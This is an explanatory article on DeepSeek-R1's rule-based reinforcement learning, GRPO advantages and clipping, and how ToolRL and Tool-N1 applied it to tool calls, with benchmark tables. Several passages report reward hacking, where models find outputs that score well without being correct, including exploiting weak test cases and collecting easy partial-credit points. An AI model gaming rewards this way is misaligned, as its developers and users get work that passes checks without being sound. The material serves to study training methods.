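# Rule-based reinforcement learning in the style of DeepSeek-R1, beyond mathematics

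## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate. Instead, a program checked the model's final answers, mostly by comparing them with known correct ones, and training made the answers that passed more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which other groups soon applied to tool calls, web search, programming, images and science questions. Researchers still disagree about how much this kind of training adds to a model and how much it draws out abilities the model already had, partly because of how the original run worked.

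### Base models, instruct models and reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages and books. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web. Both R1 models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

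Developers then have two main ways to make a base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete sampled output a rollout. A model trained in these ways to follow instructions is an instruct model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is the instruct version of DeepSeek-V3-Base. Reinforcement learning can start from either a base model or an instruct model, and the choice makes a large difference.

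Before 2025, the reward usually came from a second neural network, called a reward model. Developers trained it on people's preferences between pairs of responses, then used it to score new responses. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI replaced the reward model with a fixed checking function on tasks such as mathematics problems, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its researchers applied RLVR as the last step of post-training. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

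*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the paper's later *Nature* version, explains the reason in its supplement. Responses written by people tend to omit reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may never find better ways to reason. DeepSeek also acknowledges there that the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that the web crawl had picked up pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

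### The reward and the prompt

R1-Zero's reward is the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depends on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its result in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the computer runs the model's code against test cases. The format reward depends only on layout, and the model earns it by placing its reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags.

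Neither part of the reward depends on the content of the reasoning. Nonsense that ends in the right number receives the same reward as a valid derivation.

DeepSeek wrapped every question in a short prompt template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, and states that the assistant first thinks and then answers, each inside its own tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any advice to reflect or to try another method, so as to observe what the model would develop without it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of templates by giving several base models 500 mathematics questions with and without them. Another model judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models tested without a template, and adding the template raised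 it.

DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. A reward model only approximates what people want, and thousands of training steps give the model being trained many chances to find and exploit its mistakes. Developers can retrain the reward model to fix them, but that takes computing power and complicates training. In an example from DeepSeek's own work in the *Nature* supplement, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept climbing over several hundred steps while the language model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which grade individual steps of the reasoning. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a given step was correct, and it ran into reward hacking again.

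Checking answers with a fixed program removes one kind of error, but a model can still find incorrect solutions that pass the check, for instance by exploiting weak test cases (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

### From rewards to updates: GRPO

DeepSeek trained the model on these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size, called the value model, to predict how much reward a half-written answer will eventually earn, and counts an answer as good if it earns more than predicted. GRPO drops the value model and instead samples several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO doesn't require rule-based rewards, and the main runs in *DeepSeekMath*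 used it with a trained reward model.

This saves memory because it requires two sets of model weights where PPO needs three, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It also avoids having to predict the final result from partial reasoning, which gets harder as reasoning gets longer because the model may revise its earlier work. The algorithm has no other special advantage. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

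For each question $q$ the model samples a group of answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise, on average over questions,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

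The ratio $\rho_i$ is the current model's probability of writing answer $i$ divided by the probability under the version that sampled it. It starts at 1. Raising $\rho_i A_i$ makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* uses a separate ratio for each token, but every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a successful answer is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it.

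Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can push the model. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers use each batch for several updates. In a companion run on a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions. By the last portion, the model has moved away from the version that wrote the answers. Once the ratio leaves the band between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction that the advantage favours, the clipped term becomes constant and stops pushing the model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates the effect at the common setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push ends, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely continuations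 far more than likely ones. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10. At that value, a successful answer can become eleven times as likely before clipping takes effect, and for failed answers the lower bound is negative, so it never applies.

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute their probabilities. It penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001 in the companion run against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Others have removed the term entirely. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, so the policy should keep producing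 similar text, whereas an answer checker works equally well on whatever the policy produces.

### A worked example

Suppose the model samples 16 answers to one question, 4 of them are correct, and the reward is simply 1 or 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The four pushes up and the twelve pushes down add up to zero. Other splits give other strengths:

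| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one answer to a hard question is correct, training pushes the model strongly toward that answer. In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so no answer gets a push. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, but in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.) Such a group takes as much computation to generate as any other but provides no training signal. In the *DAPO* experiments, the share of questions with all answers correct kept growing during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch.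 The ByteDance team responded by sampling extra questions and discarding every group that was all right or all wrong. With that change, the last of several, their score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 42 to 50. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that these groups also make the remaining signal in a batch noisier.

The all-wrong row matters more for what training can add. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15% of the time, so the accuracy reward occasionally provides a signal to learn from. If the model never solves the problem, the reward provides no such signal, however long the run. Liu and colleagues make the same point about base models, so before any training they checked whether each of theirs could reach correct answers within eight samples, and all of them could.

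The format reward complicates this slightly. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong but 8 have the tags in place, the rewards differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns to use the tags without having solved anything. Later, when every answer has the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the advantage. Layout should therefore improve first and quickly. Some of the early rise in a benchmark score may come from the scoring program finding answers it previously missed, which can be called format gain.

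### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 rollouts, for about 5.3 million in total. The run took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates the rental cost at 202,000 US dollars, excluding the far larger cost of pretraining the base model.

The main result is on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students whose answers are all whole numbers. DeepSeek measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, by averaging over 16 sampled answers to each problem. The revised paper reports that pass@1 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. The first version, from January 2025, gave a final figure of 71.0%, and both figures are still cited. The *Nature* supplement breaks down progress by difficulty on a larger, easier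 collection of competition problems. Accuracy on the easy levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. The model was therefore already solving more than half of the hardest of these problems near the start of training, and most of the later gain came from solving such problems more reliably. The AIME gain could more easily include new skills, but pass@1 cannot confirm this because it rises whether a model acquires a skill or uses an existing one more often.

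The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model learning by itself to spend more time on hard problems, and reported that habits such as rechecking earlier steps appeared along the way, including a much-quoted "aha moment". Some of the growth may have other causes. DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length at step 8,200, which allowed longer answers in the last part of the run. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO, in its token-by-token form, is biased towards long wrong answers because it divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized ten times as much per token as one of 10,000. When they removed this division, in a version called Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up. It is hard to say how much this bias contributed to R1-Zero's longer answers, because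 the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and shows no division by length.

The same critique covers the division by the standard deviation in the advantage formula. This division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which is consistent with the 3.87 in the table. DeepSeek has since dropped it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, though the division by length remains.

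DeepSeek published the weights but not the training code or data, and the published description does not seem to be enough to reproduce the result. The ByteDance team ran plain GRPO on the 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek used for its companion run and reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek reported.

### What the model trained on

Because the first reports led with AIME, R1-Zero acquired a reputation as a mathematics experiment. The training data do not bear this out. The *Nature* supplement lists four kinds of questions with rule-checked answers:

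| Field | Questions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final number, expression or equation against a reference |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Hidden test cases; a project's unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option, out of four to eight |
| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option, or a number |

Mathematics makes up under a third of the total. Nearly half of the science questions are about chemistry, and most of the rest about biology and physics. The logic set mixes brain teasers from the web with generated puzzles, such as ciphers and the "24 game", in which the player must combine given numbers to make 24. The bug fixes come from real issues on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. (DeepSeek's summary table counts only 17,000 code questions in all; the 8,000 bug fixes appear in the accompanying text.)

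Answers in all these fields are easy to mark, and DeepSeek chose questions within each field partly for the same reason. It left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot readily tell whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. For science it used multiple-choice questions, which are trivial to mark but can be answered correctly by guessing. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question yield four correct answers on average, the same split worked out above, and GRPO would then strengthen whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. Over many questions these accidents should roughly cancel out, but they add noise that questions with numerical answers do not.

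On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 73.3% in the first version of the paper, while the ordinary instruct model DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1%. The two models differ in all of their post-training, so the gap suggests that the recipe may help beyond mathematics but doesn't measure its effect.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was unpleasant to read because it switched between languages while reasoning, typically Chinese and English, and its answers lacked ordinary formatting. DeepSeek-R1, the product version, was trained in four stages.

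DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, which it calls cold-start data. The examples began as R1-Zero outputs with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

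In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the stage-two model and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to the questions that rules could not check. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, then returned to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on the whole set. The fourth stage used reinforcement learning again, this time on both reasoning questions and general requests. Rules scored the reasoning answers, and trained reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, barely above R1-Zero's revised figure.

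R1's training used imitation, human editing and reward models, all of which R1-Zero was designed to avoid. DeepSeek gave R1's reasoning a first-person, thinking-aloud style because users like it, and warns that these vivid patterns mainly reflect its own engineering and are not a sign of human-like intelligence. Studies of how R1 phrases its reasoning therefore partly measure the effect of the cold-start data.

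Later papers use "R1-style" for both procedures, and often for something that matches neither. The term is useful for what the two have in common: a rule-based reward for correctness and format, several sampled answers per question, and no supervision of the reasoning itself. A group that applies this to an instruct model uses R1-Zero's reward but starts from a model already trained to answer questions and follow a format. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that have R1 in their names but were made by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage three and applied no reinforcement learning to them.

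### The gaps DeepSeek left open

In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek reported that R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at several tasks. These included function calling, where a model must produce a correctly structured request to an outside program, and output in JSON, a strict data format that such requests often use. R1 also did worse in conversations over several turns, probably because nearly all of the fine-tuning examples consist of a single question and a single reply.

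Software engineering was the other weak spot. R1 did well on contest problems, but it was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on benchmarks of real engineering work. DeepSeek attributed this to the long time it takes to check a change to a real program. Because every rollout needs its own check, DeepSeek had made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning in this area. It proposed running the checks in parallel with the training, or filtering software data for correct solutions and fine-tuning on those.

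These gaps were more in data and infrastructure than in the reward, since a program can compare a function call with a reference or run a project's tests. DeepSeek has since filled many of them. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks that involve tools, and it kept GRPO with rule-based rewards for both reasoning and agent work. By September 2026, its compact model *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) led open models on cybersecurity tasks. In early 2025, however, R1's training method was still largely untested on tool use, which was among the first areas where other groups tried it.

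## Training reports on calling tools correctly

Within months of R1's release, two research groups applied similar training to tool calls. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign trained small Qwen and Llama models. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and Pennsylvania State University worked mainly with somewhat larger Qwen models. Both papers are training reports, in which the researchers train a model, run it on a benchmark, and compare its score with those of the starting model and a few alternatives, usually including SFT.

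A training report can show that a procedure raised a score on a particular test. If it includes a comparison with SFT on the same examples, it also gives some indication of whether reinforcement learning was necessary. The report is weak evidence about the source of the gain. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format, and the test questions may have been in the starting model's pretraining data. Most groups do one training run per setting, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance. A rise in pass@1, such as R1-Zero's on AIME, need not mean that the model has learned a new skill. For tool calls, the starting model's score is the least reliable number. Published scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before further training range from 66% to 87% on the same set of questions.

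### Scoring a call against a reference

To let a model use tools, a developer lists them in the prompt, each with a name, a description and its parameters. The model replies with the name of a tool and a value for each parameter, usually in JSON, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. If a user asks for the temperature in Paris in Celsius, the model might call `get_weather(city=Paris, unit=C)`.

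If the training data contain a reference call for each request, a program can check the model's call without running it. The program parses both calls into a tool name and a set of parameter–value pairs and compares them, so the order of the parameters makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage over SFT, which trains the model to reproduce the reference token by token. The comparison is reliable only when each request has a single right answer. If the user never mentioned a unit, Celsius and Fahrenheit may both be acceptable, but the program will mark one of them wrong.

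Qian and colleagues give partial credit. Let $G$ be the set of reference calls, $N_G$ and $N_P$ the sets of tool names in the reference and in the model's output, and $K_j$ and $\hat K_j$ the parameter names in reference call $j$ and in the model's matching call. The program computes

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j \cup \hat K_j|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \big(\text{number of correct values in call } j\big).$$

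The first two terms measure overlap: shared names divided by all names that appear on either side. The highest possible sum is $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K_j|$, and the full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning, calls and reply appear in the required fields and order, and 0 otherwise. The total therefore ranges from −3 to 4. If the output contains several calls, the program pairs them with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest score.

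Tool-N1 uses a much simpler reward. It is 1 if the format is correct and every tool name, parameter and value matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

For the Paris request, the reference has one call and two parameters, so $S_{\max}$ is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Three possible outputs, all in the right layout, score as follows:

| Model's call | Name | Parameter names | Values | ToolRL reward | Tool-N1 reward |
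|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather(city=Paris, unit=C)` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| `get_weather(city=Paris, unit=F)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| `get_weather(city=Paris)` | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |

The call with the wrong unit earns three of the four points, which gives 6 × 0.75 − 3 = 1.5, plus 1 for layout. The call without a unit earns 2.5 of the four points, which gives 0.75, plus 1 for layout.

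Suppose the model samples four answers, two with the wrong unit and two with no unit. Under the binary reward all four get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the graded reward the mean is 2.125 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so the advantages are +1 for the answers with a unit and −1 for those without, and training pushes the model towards including a unit.

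That push makes an incorrect call more likely, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it is as strong as a push towards a correct call. The effect fades once the group contains a correct call. In a group with one correct call, one with the wrong unit and two with no unit, the advantages are +1.63, 0 and −0.82 for each of the last two, so the call with the wrong unit is no longer reinforced.

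### ToolRL's results

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples from three existing collections of tool calls. Half came from ToolACE, which includes requests that the model should answer without a tool. A quarter came from xLAM, where a request may need several calls, and a quarter from a version of Hammer with randomized tool names, so the model has to rely on the tools' descriptions. They split longer exchanges into single steps and put the earlier steps in the prompt, so each rollout is one reply. They left out the KL penalty and sampled 4 rollouts per question over 15 passes through the data. A run therefore used about 240,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and fit on two GPUs.

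All the runs started from instruct models. The paper calls its main setting "GRPO cold start", meaning reinforcement learning without prior SFT. DeepSeek uses the term in the opposite way, with "cold-start data" meaning the examples for an initial round of SFT.

The main test was version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as the de facto standard for tool calling and reports that the best models do well on single calls but still struggle with memory and long tasks. For single calls, the scoring program parses the output into a syntax tree, so it can accept reordered arguments while still enforcing the right data types (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026).

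Version 3 of the benchmark has three groups of questions. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,390 single-turn questions in the "non-live" group, 2,251 in the "live" group, and 800 multi-turn questions in the third. The benchmark's creators curated the non-live questions, and users contributed the live ones. *STAR* (2026) warns that models may have seen the non-live questions in training. In about 1,100 of the single-turn questions, none of the available tools fits, and the right response is to call none of them. The overall score is an average that, judging by the published figures, weights the three groups about equally.

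Overall scores on BFCL, in percent, were:

| Starting model | Untrained | SFT on 4,000 examples | SFT on 400, then GRPO | GRPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.41 | 40.67 | 40.93 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.04 | 41.97 | 46.42 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.97 | 36.53 | 39.25 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.09 | 44.16 | 42.54 | 44.10 |

GRPO beat SFT by 22 points on the largest Qwen model and tied with it on Llama. Qian and colleagues suggest that Llama adapts less well to this kind of training, and later experiments examine this difference. With the same reward, the 7B model reached only 46.68% under PPO. However, the team reused roughly the GRPO settings, and PPO is sensitive to tuning.

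Much of the 22-point gap arises because SFT left the 7B model worse than no training did, which is odd for 4,000 ordinary examples. The SFT examples included reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the model may have learned the style of that reasoning without learning to call tools correctly. Poor data quality is another possible cause. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), SFT on raw data lowered a model's non-live accuracy by 57 points, while SFT on a cleaned version came within 3.3 points of the starting model and improved its multi-turn score. The *ToolRL* table also seems to contain an error, because the 3B and 7B models have nearly identical rows for SFT on 400 examples.

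The 7B model gained little on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, which tests tool use in dialogues with 73 tools, its score rose from 62.48% to 64.66% overall but fell six points on the hardest level. Bamboogle's questions require combining two facts, which the model could look up with a search tool. Its accuracy there rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, or three more correct answers out of 125.

The smaller models improved much more on API-Bank. The 1.5B model went from 30.65% to 63.15% and the 3B model from 51.59% to 67.00%. After training, all three Qwen models were within four points of each other, and the 3B model was ahead of the 7B. The small models may have had trouble following the prompt's conventions until training fixed that, which would help less with a model that already followed them well.

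### Longer reasoning did not help

Because R1-Zero's answers had grown longer as its scores rose, Qian and colleagues tried rewarding length directly. They added a reward of up to one point for longer reasoning, with the full point given at a target length of 512, roughly twice what the untrained models usually wrote. The models wrote more, but on BFCL the 1.5B model fell from 46.20% to 33.23% and the 3B model from 52.98% to 48.89%, while Llama rose slightly from 44.10% to 44.98%. Raising the target gradually during training worked no better, and the 1.5B model fell to 28.51%.

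The length reward mainly hurt the 1.5B model's ability to decline unsuitable tools. The model correctly declined them 5% of the time, down from 56%, while its accuracy on ordinary non-live calls fell only from 78% to 71%. Perhaps a small model that has to keep writing eventually produces a reason to use whatever tool is available, though the paper does not test this.

Zhang and colleagues did not reward longer replies. During training, their 7B model's replies stayed about the same length, and their 14B model's became shorter. Some reasoning still helped, as average accuracy dropped from 84.82% to 81.94% when they stopped requiring it. Most of these questions require a single decision about which tool to call and with what values, so longer reasoning may add little. The result may not hold for tasks with many dependent steps.

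### Tool-N1's results

Zhang and colleagues used far more data, about 70,000 examples from xLAM and ToolACE after cleaning. They sampled 5 rollouts per question and kept a weak KL penalty. Their main models, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaged 84.82% and 85.97% respectively over the live and non-live parts of BFCL, compared with 83.97% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They report that the 7B model gained over 20 points on API-Bank and over 30 on ACEBench.

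The evaluation excluded multi-turn questions from all three benchmarks, so the results show only how well the model makes the next call, not whether it can complete a task that takes several calls. The training data did include some multi-turn exchanges, split into single steps as in *ToolRL*.

The gains depended on the starting model. The 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models improved only a little, while the larger ones improved substantially. The 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 finished below the Qwen model of similar size. The paper's plot of these scores leaves out the Llama models' results before training, so it does not show how much of the gap already existed.

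The most useful part of the paper is a comparison of training methods on the same 5,518 examples from ToolACE. Average BFCL scores were:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on the calls alone | 81.47 |
| SFT on calls with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 82.71 |
| SFT with reasoning on half the data, then reinforcement learning on the other half | 83.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on half the data | 83.01 |
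| Reinforcement learning on all the data | 83.24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning, a common sequence, has no advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Their results support that conclusion but give much weaker support to the claim that reinforcement learning beats SFT, since its margin over SFT with reasoning is half a point. Each average covers about 3,400 test questions, few enough that the choice of questions alone could explain a half-point difference, even without variation between training runs. Doubling the data for reinforcement learning added only 0.23 points.

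The same paper also makes the stronger claim that Tool-N1 beats published SFT models trained on the same sources, such as xLAM-8B, by more than six points. But those models have 8 billion parameters, so they started from a different model than Qwen2.5-7B. The five-way comparison is fairer, and in it the 22-point advantage reported in *ToolRL* nearly disappears.

### Untrained scores that disagree

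The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in at least four papers, which makes it possible to check the baselines. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports its BFCL scores alongside those of many other models. Zhang and colleagues' main results table, which uses the leaderboard's official script and its state in April 2025, agrees with *ToLeaP* to within half a point. The others are lower:

| Source of the untrained score | Non-live calls (%) | Live (%) | Multi-turn (%) |
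|---|---|---|---|
| *ToLeaP* | 86.81 | 67.53 | 6.12 |
| Zhang and colleagues, main results | 86.46 | 67.44 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, data experiment | 73.94 | 61.14 | – |
| Feng and colleagues | 68.98 | 63.31 | 8.88 |
| Qian and colleagues | 66.02 | 53.51 | 4.25 |

The prompt is the most likely cause. Qian and colleagues tested the untrained models with ToolRL's own prompt, which requires a specific layout that the models had not been trained to produce. Feng and colleagues adopted the same prompt design.

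Measured from *ToLeaP*'s figures, *ToolRL*'s training raised the 7B model's overall score by roughly 6 points instead of the reported 16. The trained model scored 86.17% on non-live calls, 74.9% on live questions and 18.12% on multi-turn ones. That is no gain on non-live calls, about 7 points on live questions and about 12 on multi-turn ones. The overall estimate is rough because ToolRL's non-live score also includes tests that execute the calls. The 3B model's gain shrinks from 20 points to about 5, nearly all of it on live questions. The 7B model's multi-turn gain may also be overstated, since Feng and colleagues got a multi-turn score of 13.25% when they repeated the training and averaged five runs.

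The *Tool-N1* gain also depends on the baseline. It is 7.9 points over the untrained score in the main results and 17.3 over the untrained score in the data experiment. Even 7.9 is too large, because the live scores in the main table do not all cover the same questions. BFCL's live score normally includes questions for which no tool fits, and the scores for GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen model include them. The scores for the two Tool-N1 models equal, to the second decimal, the accuracy on the 1,351 live questions that require a call. If the live score counts only those questions, the untrained 7B model's live score is 75.1% instead of 67.4%, and training raises its overall average by about 4 points. GPT-4o's average also rises, to 84.4%, which nearly erases the trained 7B model's lead.

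A gain of 4 to 6 points over a properly prompted starting model is much smaller than either abstract suggests, but it is still useful, particularly from 4,000 examples and two GPUs.

### Graded or all-or-nothing

The two papers also disagree about whether the reward should include partial credit. When a variant of ToolRL gave credit only for an exact match, BFCL scores fell from 46.20% to 36.72% for the 1.5B model, from 44.10% to 35.95% for the Llama model, and from 52.98% to 51.40% for the 3B model. Qian and colleagues conclude that finer grading helps. Zhang and colleagues found that partial credit lowered their 7B model's average score, from 84.82% with the binary reward to 83.74% with partial credit for layout and 82.58% with partial credit for layout and tool name. They suspect reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect the easy points instead of getting the whole call right.

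The partial credit in the second experiment is very different from ToolRL's. A reply earned 0.2 for the right layout and 0.2 for the right tool name, but no partial credit for arguments. Both wrong calls in the Paris example would earn 0.4, so a group made up of them would still produce no signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested partial credit for what the model probably found easy, but not for argument values, which are harder to get right and where partial credit could help.

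The strength of the starting model probably also matters. A model that gets most calls right will seldom produce a group with no exact match, so the binary reward wastes few questions. This would explain why exact matching lowered the score of the 3B Qwen model by under two points but those of the weaker 1.5B and Llama models by eight or more, and why Tool-N1's smallest models hardly improved. Wasted questions also matter less with 70,000 questions than with 4,000.

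Results also depend on the choice of test. In *ToolRL*, the 1.5B model trained with the exact-match reward was nearly as accurate on non-live calls as the one trained with the graded reward (76% against 78%). But it correctly declined unsuitable tools only 12% of the time, compared with 56% for the graded reward. The live scores for the Tool-N1 models leave out questions that test whether a model declines unsuitable tools.

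Direct comparisons slightly favour graded rewards. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with each reward and averaged five evaluation runs. The overall BFCL score was 53.91% with Tool-N1's reward and 56.96% with ToolRL's graded reward. Live accuracy was identical, and the difference came from non-live and multi-turn questions. Feng and colleagues do not explicitly say that both training runs used the same 4,000 examples.

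*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does specify the same examples, and reports 53.91% with the binary reward and 57.73% with the graded one. Its binary result matches Feng and colleagues' exactly in every column of both benchmarks, so it should not count as a second measurement. With a scheduler that chooses questions of suitable difficulty for each pass through the data, the scores were 57.38% and 60.05%. A graded reward seems to add about three points for a 7B model trained on a few thousand examples. Neither study tests it at the scale of Tool-N1's data.

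### Reward design since then

The main idea in *MATCH* is a compromise. ToolRL adds up the components of its score, so a call can earn points for arguments that belong to the wrong tool. Under the formulas in *ToolRL*, calling `get_forecast(city=Paris, unit=C)` in the Paris example would earn 2.5, the same as calling the right tool with the wrong unit. The actual program may be stricter than the formulas, because Feng and colleagues describe the parameter score as conditional on the right tool name. The tool's name also counts for less when the tool has more parameters, and with ten parameters it is worth one-twelfth of the points.

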